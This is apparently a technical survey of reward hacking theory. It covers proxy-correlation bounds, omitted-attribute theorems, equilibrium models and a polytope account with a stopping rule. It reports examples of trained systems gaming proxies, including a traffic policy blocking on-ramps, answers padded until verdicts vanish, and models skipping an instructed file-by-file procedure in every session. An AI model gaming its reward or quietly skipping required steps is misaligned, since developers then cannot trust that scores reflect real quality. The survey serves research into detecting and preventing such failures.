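Instead of independence, Laidlaw and colleagues assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r above zero on the base policy's behaviour, which is easier to estimate. Away from that behaviour, the two may differ by any amount. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times while cars drive as people do. A policy trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway moving but left other cars stuck.

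Their theorem gives a lower bound on the gain in true reward. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

The χ² divergence is the average of π/π0 − 1 under the new policy π, where π0 is the base policy. It equals e^(D₂) − 1, where D₂ is the Rényi divergence of order 2.

When both are standardised, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √χ² of its standard deviations. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward. The argument assumes finite variances, but not independence or a particular tail.

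Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the bound by finding the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation:

true gain ≥ r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

The sharper bound is positive in exactly the same cases as the original, when the proxy gain exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²). It promises a larger improvement but doesn't extend the range in which improvement is certain. For best-of-n with normally distributed scores, it gives these values in standard deviations:

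| n | Proxy gain | Worst true gain, r = 0.5 | Worst true gain, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 1.77 | −0.88 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 2.34 | −3.2 | −0.10 |

Even with a correlation of 0.9, the guarantee stops applying just before n = 60, but the true reward need not fall there. If the two rewards were jointly normal, the true reward would have risen by 2.1 standard deviations at n = 64.

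The guarantee stops being useful much sooner when training reaches strange outputs. If Llama wrote the high-scoring string from the earlier search 1% of the time, its KL divergence would be about 13 nats, but its χ² divergence would be about 10^578. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend a χ² penalty instead of a KL penalty. In their language-model experiment, the best χ² penalty gave a true reward of 16.94 and the best KL penalty gave 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the base policy. The gap between the penalties is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, so the experiment is stronger evidence for using a penalty than for choosing χ² over KL.

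Estimating r requires a sample of the base policy's outputs and a trustworthy judgement of each. Liu and colleagues note that the exact correlation is uncertain in practice. Rare outputs can make the estimate badly wrong. In the earlier toy case with a one-in-a-trillion string of gibberish, a sample of a million answers would almost certainly give a correlation of exactly 1, but the true correlation is 0.28 because that string accounts for most of the proxy's variance.

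### Does the theory predict anything without independence?

A sceptic can argue that the theorems explain very little once the error is allowed to depend on what is wanted. For any curve of average true reward against proxy score, defining the error as the difference between the two rewards gives a model with exactly that curve, even one that rises and falls repeatedly. If some form of dependence is compatible with every outcome, then "the error was dependent" explains an outcome only after the fact. Kwa and colleagues partly agree, since they found that the intuitive ways of weakening independence make their claims false.

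The objection is correct about what one can deduce from tails alone, but people can measure dependence, at least within the range of their data. For best-of-n, the average true reward at each proxy rank determines the whole curve of average true reward against n, and ten thousand marked answers to a problem are enough to estimate that curve for n in the hundreds. One can therefore estimate the relation from single answers and then test its predictions on best-of-n.

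In gradient training, it also matters which outputs have the errors. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that a bad output can do harm even if its proxy reward is too low for training to finally settle on it. If its proxy reward is above the current policy's average, training may move towards it and stall there, which delays the rise in true reward. A histogram of errors doesn't show this, because it doesn't record which outputs have which errors.

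The sceptic's point still holds beyond the range of the data. Extending a measured curve to n in the millions, or to outputs the base policy almost never produces, requires an assumption about the shape of the dependence, such as normally distributed scores in each group. Sampling from the base policy can't confirm that assumption in the region where the prediction depends on it.

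## Does leaving attributes out of a reward do the damage the theorem predicts?

A proxy's error may depend on the true reward because effort that goes into what the proxy counts can't go into what it leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) build a theorem on this idea in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. The theorem needs no assumptions about tails or independence because their model contains no probabilities.

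### The model

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s1, …, sL), one for each attribute the designer values. The true reward U(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute. A state is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and rises with every attribute, so more of any attribute uses up more of a shared resource. Each attribute i cannot fall below a minimum, b_i.

The proxy reward depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume only two things about the optimiser, that it moves continuously through feasible states and that the proxy reward approaches its supremum, the highest value that any feasible state allows (possibly infinity).

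By Theorem 1, if the path settles at some point, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. If one were above its floor, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise a rewarded attribute. Driving an omitted attribute to its floor may do no harm if the floor is tolerable.

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which leaving attributes out does harm. The set of feasible states with a true reward of at least u is compact for every level u if and only if the following holds: for every u and every incomplete proxy, optimisation eventually brings the true reward down to u or lower, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Compact means closed and bounded. Continuity already makes the set closed, so the condition is that it is also bounded, meaning that any state far enough out is either infeasible or has a true reward below u.

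The main step of the proof starts from the feasible state with the highest proxy reward among the acceptable ones, meaning those with a true reward of at least u. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly frees resources to raise a rewarded one. The new state has a higher proxy reward than any acceptable state, so its true reward must be below u. An optimiser that approaches the supremum of the proxy reward must therefore end up in unacceptable states.

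Compactness fails if attributes can be traded at a constant rate without limit. Suppose the true reward is U = s1 + s2 and the constraint is s1 + s2 ≤ 2. An optimiser rewarded only for s1 can increase it without limit by lowering s2 by the same amount, while U stays at 2.

Proposition 1 gives a sufficient condition for compactness, which amounts to diminishing returns. Define the sensitivity of attribute i as

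(∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i),

the true reward gained per unit of resource spent on it. The set is compact if U and C are both sums of separate functions of each attribute, every sensitivity tends to zero without ever rising as its attribute grows, and every ∂C/∂s_i stays above some positive constant.

Theorem 2 is a claim about the limit, and it covers every path that gets there.

### Two examples with different endings

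Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender. The designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true reward is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement.

| Start | True reward at the start | A state on the way | True reward there | Proxy optimum | True reward there |
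|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 16 | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 |
| (1, 1, 3, 3) | 8 | (6.4, 6.4, 3, 3) | 18.8 | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 |

From (1, 1, 7, 7), the true reward can rise to 20, but it ends below where it began. The proxy optimum is still a large improvement on (1, 1, 3, 3), because that start uses only 20 of the 100 units of resource, so the optimiser can raise revenue and engagement a long way before it has to take resources from the other two attributes.

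Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the example meets the conditions of Theorem 2. Strictly, it does so only if zero is the lowest value an attribute can take. Resource use depends on the square of each attribute, so a diversity of −3 uses as much resource as a diversity of 3. The optimiser therefore gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero, and the true reward never has to fall below 14.1.

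A different constraint removes that protection. Let the true reward be s1 + s2, let the proxy be s1 alone, and require

s1 + exp(s1) + s2 + exp(s2) ≤ 2.

The best state is (0, 0), with a true reward of 0. The left side increases with both attributes everywhere, and the example satisfies Proposition 1. Lowering s2 now always frees some of the resource, although each further reduction raises s1 by less.

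| Floor of s2 | Highest s1 the optimiser can reach | True reward there |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| −10 | 2.27 | −7.7 |
| −100 | 4.58 | −95.4 |

Driving s2 from 0 to −100 raises s1 by only about 4.6. Returns diminish in both examples, so the difference is whether damaging an omitted attribute keeps freeing something the optimiser can use.

### What is scarce when a language model trains?

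The KL budget is one candidate for the shared resource. Suppose the attributes of the base policy's answers are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and measure each from its average. Shifting the averages by m1, …, mL then costs at least

½(m1² + … + mL²)

nats. A budget of 50 nats gives exactly the recommender's constraint, with squares summing to at most 100. The base policy sits at (0, 0, 0, 0) and has spent none of it. Making an omitted attribute worse costs KL divergence instead of freeing it, so the best use of the budget leaves the omitted attributes where they were. A KL budget alone therefore doesn't do the damage that the theorem predicts.

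This changes when the attributes are correlated. If the one rewarded attribute has a correlation of −0.3 with an omitted one, the best policy at 10 nats raises the rewarded attribute by 4.5 and lowers the omitted one by 1.3. The designer still gains if she values the two equally, but loses if she values the omitted one five times as much. The harm here comes from how the attributes vary together in the base policy's answers, which is the kind of dependence the previous section covered. Scarcity does not determine whether the omitted attribute rises or falls.

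Answer length fits the theorem better. In Sahoo and Shenk's legal experiment, the proxy rewarded padding but omitted the yes-or-no verdict, and both had to fit within a limited number of tokens. Most answers ended up without a verdict. If this happened because the answers ran out of tokens first, which isn't yet certain, it is close to what Theorem 1 describes, where competition for a fixed resource drives an omitted attribute almost to its minimum.

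A network's capacity is also finite, so skill at one task could in principle limit skill at another. Nobody knows the rate of this tradeoff, and it probably isn't fixed, since different skills share parameters. This makes capacity the hardest resource to represent with a function like C.

### Do omitted qualities suffer in practice?

In economics, two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and complements if effort on one makes the other easier (*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, 2026). The attribute model treats all attributes as substitutes because they compete for a shared resource. But a neural network that learns to check its reasoning may become both more accurate and more coherent, and rewarding accuracy alone would then improve both.

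The most direct test comes from Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, against a reward model with 8 billion parameters, using the group-average policy gradient with a KL penalty for 600 updates. In some runs they also charged the model for length, so that its reward was

reward model score − λ · (tokens / 100),

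with λ at 0, 4 or 8 and four random seeds for each. They then measured several qualities that this formula doesn't name.

| Quality | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence that the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
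| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Unchanged | Unchanged |

With no length penalty, 600 updates against an ordinary reward model left trivia accuracy and stated confidence at the level of the model before training. This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, since the runs were nowhere near a supremum and the reward model may well partly reward accuracy. It does show that omitted qualities don't start to decline as soon as training begins, as one would expect if the base policy has slack, like the recommender that starts at (1, 1, 3, 3).

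Accuracy fell by 15 percentage points under the length penalty, which resembles the predicted trade-off, but a shortage of tokens may not be the cause. Trivia answers need only a few words, so a shortage can't easily explain why the model gets them wrong. The unchanged multiple-choice score also suggests that the model hadn't lost much knowledge. Lamparth and colleagues propose that the policy learns to sound sure because a length penalty discourages hedging and reward models tend to score unhedged answers well. On this account, the harm spreads through stylistic habits that occur together, and attributes don't need to compete for a limited resource.

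Lamparth and colleagues also found that a correlation between two qualities in existing answers doesn't guarantee that training on one will change the other. In their training runs, a length penalty didn't significantly change how often the model gave in to a user's objections. One might have expected more sycophancy, because among 14,375 answers by eight models to people asking whether they had behaved badly, those that took the asker's side were about 125 characters shorter.

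Reward models also differ in which side of the trade-off they reward. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) says that reward models often score long answers highly whether or not they help. But of the five reward models that *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested on grade-school maths, only the oldest fitted this description. It preferred the correct solution to an incorrect one 84% of the time when the correct one was verbose, and 50% when it was concise. The other four preferred the correct solution more often when it was concise, in one case 81% of the time compared with 56%. Optimising against the oldest model would put brevity at risk, while optimising against the newer ones might put thorough explanation at risk, at least in maths.

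Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, reports an omitted quality at its lowest possible level. He asked six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, to open files one at a time, and in all 60 sessions under the default wording they used a shortcut instead. Shin argues that training rewards the text of an answer and not the procedure behind it. His evidence for this cause is indirect, because he tested the models only after that training and their developers' rewards aren't public. Removing the tools that made the shortcut possible raised compliance to 75% with no change in training.

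### Wrong weights instead of missing attributes

A reward model takes the whole answer as input, so almost any quality that shows in the text can affect its score. Its typical fault is to give a quality the wrong weight rather than to leave it out. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the preferences of four reward models with people's, using pairs of answers that differed in one feature. The gap was above 50% for vagueness and for jargon, and about 15% for a structured layout. A reward model that prefers vague answers rewards the policy for reducing clarity, even if doing so frees no resources. The attribute model excludes such a proxy because its proxies always rise with the attributes they contain.

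Neth (2026) objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the model covers too few kinds of proxy. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) follow his suggestion and study proxies that rise with every attribute the designer values but trade the attributes off differently than the true reward does. They assume that the set of feasible states is bounded and prove a theorem about the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. There is a proxy of this kind whose optimization is sure to bring the true reward to η or below if and only if some state on the frontier has a true reward of η or less.

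In the recommender example, a proxy that includes every attribute can do worse than one that omits two, if its weights are far enough off. The frontier includes the point (10, 0, 0, 0), which has a true reward of 10. A proxy that weights the four attributes 1,000, 1, 1 and 1 has its optimum almost exactly there, with a true reward of 10.03. The proxy that ignored two attributes but weighted the other two correctly reached 14.1.

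Cross and colleagues say they prove only that bad proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce one. Under their result, optimizing a proxy that rises with every attribute always leads to the frontier, so such a proxy can do terrible harm only if the frontier contains a terrible state.

### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, put the same idea into the form of an economic model, in which a worker with limited effort neglects whatever the employer doesn't measure. They start from four axioms:

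- The quality of an output has at least two dimensions, none of which can fall below zero.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
- The agent responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a finite budget of effort.

They also need a stronger assumption, which they don't list as an axiom. The agent must behave as if it maximised a weighted sum of the qualities, with diminishing returns to effort on each. The designer gives quality i a weight w_i, and the evaluation gives it a weight r_i if it covers that quality. The agent's weight is then λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i for a quality that the evaluation covers and (1 − λ)w_i for one it doesn't, where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives the agent rather than the designer's own aims.

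From this they prove that the agent never spends more than the ideal effort on an uncovered quality, and usually spends less, and that the true reward is below the best achievable. Suppose the designer values two qualities equally, each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the effort budget is 100. The ideal split is 50 and 50, which gives a true reward of 14.1. If the evaluation covers only one quality, with r = 1 and λ = 0.5, the agent spends 80 on that quality and 20 on the other, which gives a true reward of 13.4.

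This conclusion is much weaker than Theorem 2's. The agent does worse than the ideal, but the model has no starting state, so we can't use it to show that optimisation made things worse. If the base policy had put 5 units of effort into the covered quality and 95 into the other, its true reward would have been 12.0, and training would have raised it. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reaches a similarly modest result. It shows that a policy is suboptimal if it doesn't choose an action that ties for the highest training reward and does better on the part the reward leaves out.

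Wang and Huang add a prediction of which qualities will get too much effort and which too little, based on the ratio of the agent's weight on each quality to the designer's. The prediction covers wrong weights as well as missing ones. They propose estimating the evaluation's weights from the reward model's gradients before deployment, but they haven't yet tested the predictions. They also accept that omitted qualities suffer less if they improve along with rewarded ones.

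They also argue that reward hacking must get worse as agents gain tools. They assume, as a fifth axiom, that the number of quality dimensions grows at least in proportion to the number of pairs of tools. Going from 10 tools to 100 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast, the share of dimensions it covers tends to zero.

The axiom implies the shrinking share but not the growing damage. The same square-root example illustrates this when all weights equal 1 and the evaluation covers a single quality.

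| Number of qualities | Share covered | True reward lost, λ = 0.5 | True reward lost, λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5% | 29% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

At λ = 0.5 the loss shrinks as coverage falls, even in absolute terms, because the trade-offs are then mainly among uncovered qualities, and the agent divides effort among those just as the designer would. At λ = 0.99 the loss grows sharply as coverage falls. The damage therefore depends at least as much on how far the agent pursues the designer's aims on the uncovered qualities as it does on coverage, and the axioms don't specify how far that is.

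### Freezing attributes and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that changing the set-up can remove the damage, and these results show which premises the theorem depends on. The proofs all keep the compactness condition and also assume that U is concave, C is convex and both are smooth.

One change is to hold the omitted attributes at their starting values and let the proxy equal the true reward with those values filled in. Every gain in proxy reward is then a gain in true reward. In the recommender example, freezing diversity and well-being when starting from (1, 1, 3, 3) leads to (6.4, 6.4, 3, 3), with a true reward of 18.8, compared with 14.1 without freezing. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), freezing them allows no improvement, because they already use 98 of the 100 units. Freezing prevents the loss but also rules out trades that the designer would welcome.

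The other change is to let the designer replace the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't help against a wasteful optimiser, which might destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a rewarded one, so the only safe choice is to switch such an optimiser off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient optimiser, which lowers an omitted attribute only as far as doing so benefits the rewarded ones. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any gain in proxy reward near the current state also raises the true reward.

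At (1, 1, 7, 7), revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.5, and diversity and well-being about 0.07. The designer should reward revenue and engagement, as the harmful proxy did, and stop at (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities are equal. The proxy was right at the start and did damage only because nobody replaced it. Combining the two remedies, by rewarding only the most and least sensitive attributes at each step and freezing the rest, leads to the best state.

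The theorem therefore depends on omitted attributes being free to fall and on the proxy staying fixed until optimisation finishes. Developers relax the first condition with a KL penalty, which roughly limits impact but restrains movement in every direction and protects no particular quality. They relax the second by stopping runs, looking at the results and correcting the reward. Whether gradient training would approach the supremum if they left it running with the same reward is a separate question.

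Correcting the reward helps only if the designer knows what is happening to the attributes she left out, because she needs the sensitivities of all the attributes to choose the next proxy. The length penalty in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues was a correction of this kind, and it lowered accuracy. They prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't catch such failures. With the same reward model, correction and test set, the correction can succeed, succeed with side effects, shift the problem onto another bias or lower the true reward, depending on the base policy. The test scores are identical in all four cases, so a tester can't tell the cases apart even if she knows the true reward of each answer.

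Measuring the newly trained policy's own outputs does distinguish the cases, if one also tracks qualities other than the one being corrected. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for removing biases from preference training and found none that reported enough to confirm a clean success. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, though a shift to an untracked quality would still go unnoticed.

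## Does the polytope account describe a trained network?

The theorem on missing attributes describes where optimisation ends up. Karwowski and colleagues (ICLR 2024) try to explain how it gets there, and in particular why the true reward should first rise and then fall. Their geometric explanation assumes a particular kind of optimiser, but not heavy tails, independent errors or missing attributes.

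### How a policy becomes a point

The occupancy measure η of a policy, introduced earlier, has one entry for every pair of a state s and an action a:

η(s, a) = Σ γ^t · P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t),

summed over all steps t = 0, 1, 2, and so on. The discount factor γ makes later steps count for less. With γ = 0.9, an agent that stays in one state and always takes the same action has an entry of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 for that pair and 0 for every other.

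The policy's expected reward is the sum of η(s, a) · R(s, a) over all state-action pairs, so it is linear in the occupancy measure η. This is simpler than expressing it in terms of the action probabilities, which usually gives a complicated function because changing an early action also changes which states the agent visits later.

The possible occupancy measures form a polytope because they are the nonnegative solutions to a set of linear equations relating how often the agent enters and leaves each state. The polytope's corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. On a face, the agent never takes a particular action in a particular state. Finding the best policy means maximizing a linear function over this polytope.

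The true reward and the proxy reward each have a direction of fastest increase within the polytope. Karwowski and colleagues use the angle between these two directions to measure how far apart the rewards are. The angle is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

### A path that turns at an edge

Steepest ascent moves the occupancy measure in whichever available direction raises the proxy reward fastest per unit of distance. This can go wrong when an agent makes a single choice among three actions. Its occupancy measure is then its three action probabilities, and the polytope is a triangle. The proxy reward is (1, 0.9, 0) and the true reward is (0.2, 1, 0). Both rewards are lowest for the third action, but the proxy reward is highest for the first and the true reward is highest for the second.

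The probabilities must add up to 1, so only the differences among a reward's values matter. Subtracting each reward's average from its values leaves (0.37, 0.27, −0.63) for the proxy and (−0.2, 0.6, −0.4) for the true reward. The cosine of the angle between these vectors is 0.34/(0.779 × 0.748), or 0.58, so the angle is about 54 degrees.

| Point on the path | Probabilities of the three actions | Proxy reward | True reward |
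|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| The path reaches an edge | 0.53, 0.47, 0 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| End | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

At first the path runs parallel to the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle is below 90 degrees. The path then reaches the edge where the third action has probability zero. It can't go any further in that direction, so it follows the edge towards the action with the higher proxy reward. This second stretch raises the proxy reward by only 0.05 and lowers the true reward by 0.38.

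The early gains come from dropping an action that scores badly under both rewards. After that, the agent can increase proxy reward further only through a choice between actions that the two rewards rank differently.

Hitting a face doesn't always cause a decline. With a true reward of (1, 0.2, 0), the same path would raise the true reward all the way to 1. Karwowski and colleagues show that a decline at the first face can happen only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy's direction and the line perpendicular to that face. In the example, those angles are 54 degrees and about 5 degrees.

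In larger polytopes the path can hit many faces in turn. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance never increases along the way. If a later stretch were steeper than an earlier one, a straight shortcut would also have been steeper than the earlier one, and steepest ascent would have taken it. Later stretches are therefore less and less aligned with the proxy, so they can more easily lower the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues use this to explain why declines become more likely as optimisation continues.

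### How often did a decline occur?

Karwowski and colleagues found a drop in 19.3% of cases in small simulated environments. These included grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, trees up to nine levels deep, and environments with random transitions and up to 512 states. The researchers drew pairs of rewards at random, set a share of the values to zero, and used one reward of each pair as the true reward. They made ten proxies per pair by blending the two rewards in different proportions, which gave 30,400 cases.

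They planned with value iteration, which repeatedly updates its estimates of how good each state is until they stop changing. They used it to compute a policy at each of 27 levels of optimisation pressure, from nearly random to nearly optimal for the proxy. They recorded a decline if the true reward at full pressure was below its highest value at any lower pressure.

The 19.3% figure counts every decline, however small, and small ones were by far the most common. The definition used also includes cases where the true reward falls from the start, which can happen when the angle is above 90 degrees. The figure depends on how the rewards were drawn. A reader of the forum post by Karwowski and colleagues called uniformly random rewards "an extremely dubious assumption", because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. Developers build reward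 models to resemble what people want, so the rate for trained reward models could be quite different.

The geometric account predicts that a larger angle should bring larger declines. In a separate set of random environments, larger angles did go with larger declines, but the angle accounted for only about 8% of the variation in their size. A weak relationship is expected, because the orientation of the faces also matters. Closer proxies also tended to reach their peak later. The number of states had no significant effect, which is mildly encouraging for applying the account to larger problems, though a few hundred states is far from the scale of a language model.

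### A stopping rule with a guarantee

The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the engineers don't know the true reward but do know that its angle to the proxy is at most θ. Theorem 1 of Karwowski and colleagues compares any two policies, A and B. Some true reward within the angle θ prefers A to B if and only if

(proxy reward of B − proxy reward of A) / ‖η_B − η_A‖ < sin(θ) · ‖M R1‖,

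where R1 is the proxy and M R1 is its projection onto the directions that exist within the polytope. Dividing both sides by ‖M R1‖ turns the left side into cos(α), where α is the angle between the move from A to B and the proxy's direction. The worst possible true reward lies a further θ away from the move. The move can therefore do harm only if α + θ is above 90 degrees, which is the same as cos(α) < sin(θ).

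The rule is to stop before the first step for which the inequality holds. (The printed pseudocode reverses the inequality, which the theorem states correctly.) If the gain per unit of distance never increases, as with steepest ascent, the policy at the stopping point has the best worst-case true reward of any policy on the path.

In the three-action example with θ = 54 degrees, the limit is 0.81 × 0.779, or 0.63. The first stretch gains 0.78 of proxy reward per unit of distance, which is above the limit, but the second gains only 0.07. The rule therefore stops at the edge, where the true reward peaks at 0.58.

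It would also stop there if the true reward were (1, 0.2, 0), whose angle to the proxy is only 44 degrees. Stopping would then leave the true reward at 0.62 when it could have reached 1. The two cases can't be distinguished using the proxy reward, so avoiding a loss of 0.38 in one means giving up a gain of 0.38 in the other.

In the experiments, the rule prevented a decline in every case. Karwowski and colleagues had drawn both rewards themselves, so they knew the exact angle between the two. Even with that knowledge, using the rule meant forgoing a good deal of true reward.

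| Environment | Average loss of true reward | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Grids with random rewards | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Grids with a path that costs nothing | 41% | 36–37% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

The ranges come from two ways of defining optimisation pressure, which gave similar results. In random environments, half of all runs lost almost nothing. In some runs the rule increased true reward, because the decline it avoided was larger than the gain it gave up. Among runs with a decline, a fitted line crosses from loss to gain when the decline is about a fifth of the full range of true reward. With smaller declines, optimising fully tended to work better than following the rule.

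Karwowski and colleagues suggest using the rule when avoiding a decline matters more than performance. They also describe a version in which engineers who reach the stopping point obtain a more accurate proxy and a tighter bound on its angle to the true reward, then continue. If the bound shrinks to zero, steepest ascent with these updates ends at the best policy for the true reward. Like the replaceable proxies in the attribute model, this version depends on someone being able to learn more about the true reward partway through.

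### Is a language model's polytope anything like these?

The premise of finitely many states and actions holds for language models. The state is the text so far and the action is the next token. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that writes answers of 256 tokens has about 10^1,203 possible answers to a prompt. Treating each complete answer as a single action gives a larger version of the triangle, with one corner per answer.

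The size matters because steepest ascent adds probability to each of these answers in proportion to its score, no matter how rare the answer is. In the earlier toy case, where a gibberish string scores a million, steepest ascent would immediately raise that string's probability faster than any other's, while training on samples would probably never draw it.

The starting point also differs. The stopping algorithm of Karwowski and colleagues starts from a policy that chooses at random, which is often far from any face. A base policy gives nearly every string of tokens a probability close to zero, so it starts very close to nearly every face. The true reward is guaranteed to rise only until the policy reaches the first face, which can be a tiny distance away. If the agent in the three-action example starts from probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, steepest ascent raises the true reward from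 0.590 to 0.595 before it reaches the edge, and then lowers it to 0.20.

Other optimisers may not give even that small rise. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) analyses a method that samples actions, keeps the successful ones and trains the policy to imitate them. For a single choice, if success depends on the proxy, the change in true reward is

Cov(true reward, proxy reward) / (average proxy reward),

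where both the covariance and the average are taken over the current policy's own actions. From equal probabilities, the covariance has the same sign as the cosine of the angle, so the two methods agree about the initial direction. From 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, the covariance is negative, because the third action, on which the rewards agree, almost never occurs. One round of imitation then lowers the true reward from 0.590 to 0.575. The angle between the rewards is still 54 degrees, but it no longer predicts what happens.

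### Shared parameters bend the path

The account also assumes that the optimiser can reach every policy. A network can't represent every policy, because even a trillion parameters couldn't set 10^1,203 probabilities separately. The policies it can represent form a curved subset with far fewer dimensions than the polytope.

Karwowski and colleagues "expect most policy optimisation algorithms" to roughly approximate steepest ascent, because steepest ascent resembles gradient-based training, but they don't prove this. A gradient method takes the direction that is steepest when distance is measured in the parameters rather than in the occupancy measure, and the same small change in parameters can change some probabilities a lot and others hardly at all.

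*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* has an exact formula for a simplified network. Each output y has a fixed list of features φ(y), and the network multiplies these by its parameters to get a logit, the number that determines the output's probability. With exact gradients and a single prompt, the logit of y changes at the rate

π(y) · A(y) · ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z) · A(z) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩,

where the sum runs over all other outputs z, and A is an output's proxy reward minus the policy's current average. The first term is the effect of the output's own score, scaled by its probability. The second is spillover from outputs that share features with it.

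Spillover can reverse the direction in which an output moves. Suppose the network in the three-action example has a single parameter, which is added to the first action's logit and subtracted from the second's. If all three actions start out equally likely, the second action's proxy reward pushes its logit up at a rate of 0.089, but the first action's higher proxy reward pushes that logit down at a rate of 0.122 through the shared parameter. The second action therefore becomes less likely, although its proxy reward is well above average.

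In this network the true reward falls from the start, from 0.40 to about 0.2, while the proxy reward climbs to 1. Steepest ascent would have raised the true reward first, because the angle between the rewards is 54 degrees and the policy starts at the centre of the triangle. A real network has far more than one parameter, and its features may well tie good answers to other good answers, in which case spillover would help. The angle between the rewards doesn't show whether spillover helps or hurts, because it doesn't depend on the network.

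A reader of the forum post by Karwowski and colleagues raised a similar doubt, writing that reinforcement learning of language models is probably "extremely dissimilar" from direct ascent in the polytope. The account could still describe such training approximately, but nobody has yet shown how closely the path of training follows the path of direct ascent.

### Can a network reach a face at all?

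Language models use a softmax, which makes each output's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. An exponential is never zero, so every output keeps some probability as long as the logits are finite. A trained network therefore never reaches a face of the polytope, but in the polytope account the path turns only when it hits one.

Some training methods keep the policy away from the faces permanently. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves this for policies in which each action has its own parameter, when they are trained with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varying its choices. If an action's probability sank towards zero, the bonus for taking it would grow without limit and eventually outweigh any reward lost by taking it. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs*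 (2026) extends the result to some policies with shared features, and shows that the logarithms of the probabilities stay bounded however long training lasts.

An action's probability can be bounded away from zero and still be extremely small. With rewards between 0 and 1, three actions, γ = 0.9 and a bonus weighted at 0.01, the argument in the 2020 proof applies only once an action's probability has fallen to about 10^−439. *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods* (2022) plots training paths within the polytope for several variants of the policy gradient, and reports that some variants of the natural gradient, which measures steps by how much they change the policy, run into the boundary.

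True reward can start to fall while the policy is still inside the polytope. Suppose the policy in the three-action example maximises the proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from equal probabilities. Its true reward rises from 0.40 to a peak of about 0.53 as β falls to about 0.37, then drops towards 0.20 as β goes to zero. At the peak, the third action still has a probability of almost 4%. The policy's path curves before it reaches the edge, because an action's probability can't fall much further once it is close to zero. A policy gradient with a separate parameter for each action also starts in the steepest direction and curves away before the edge.

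The softmax therefore removes the sharp corner but leaves the mechanism behind it in place. Karwowski and colleagues computed smoothed policies of this kind instead of following the faces exactly, so their experiments could show declines only because the mechanism remains after smoothing.

### Who knows the angle?

The stopping rule requires a bound on the angle, and Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds if the bound is wrong. In the worst case, the true reward can then fall as far as it would have without the rule. They suggest estimating the angle from the amount of data used to train a reward model, or from expert judgements of the true reward.

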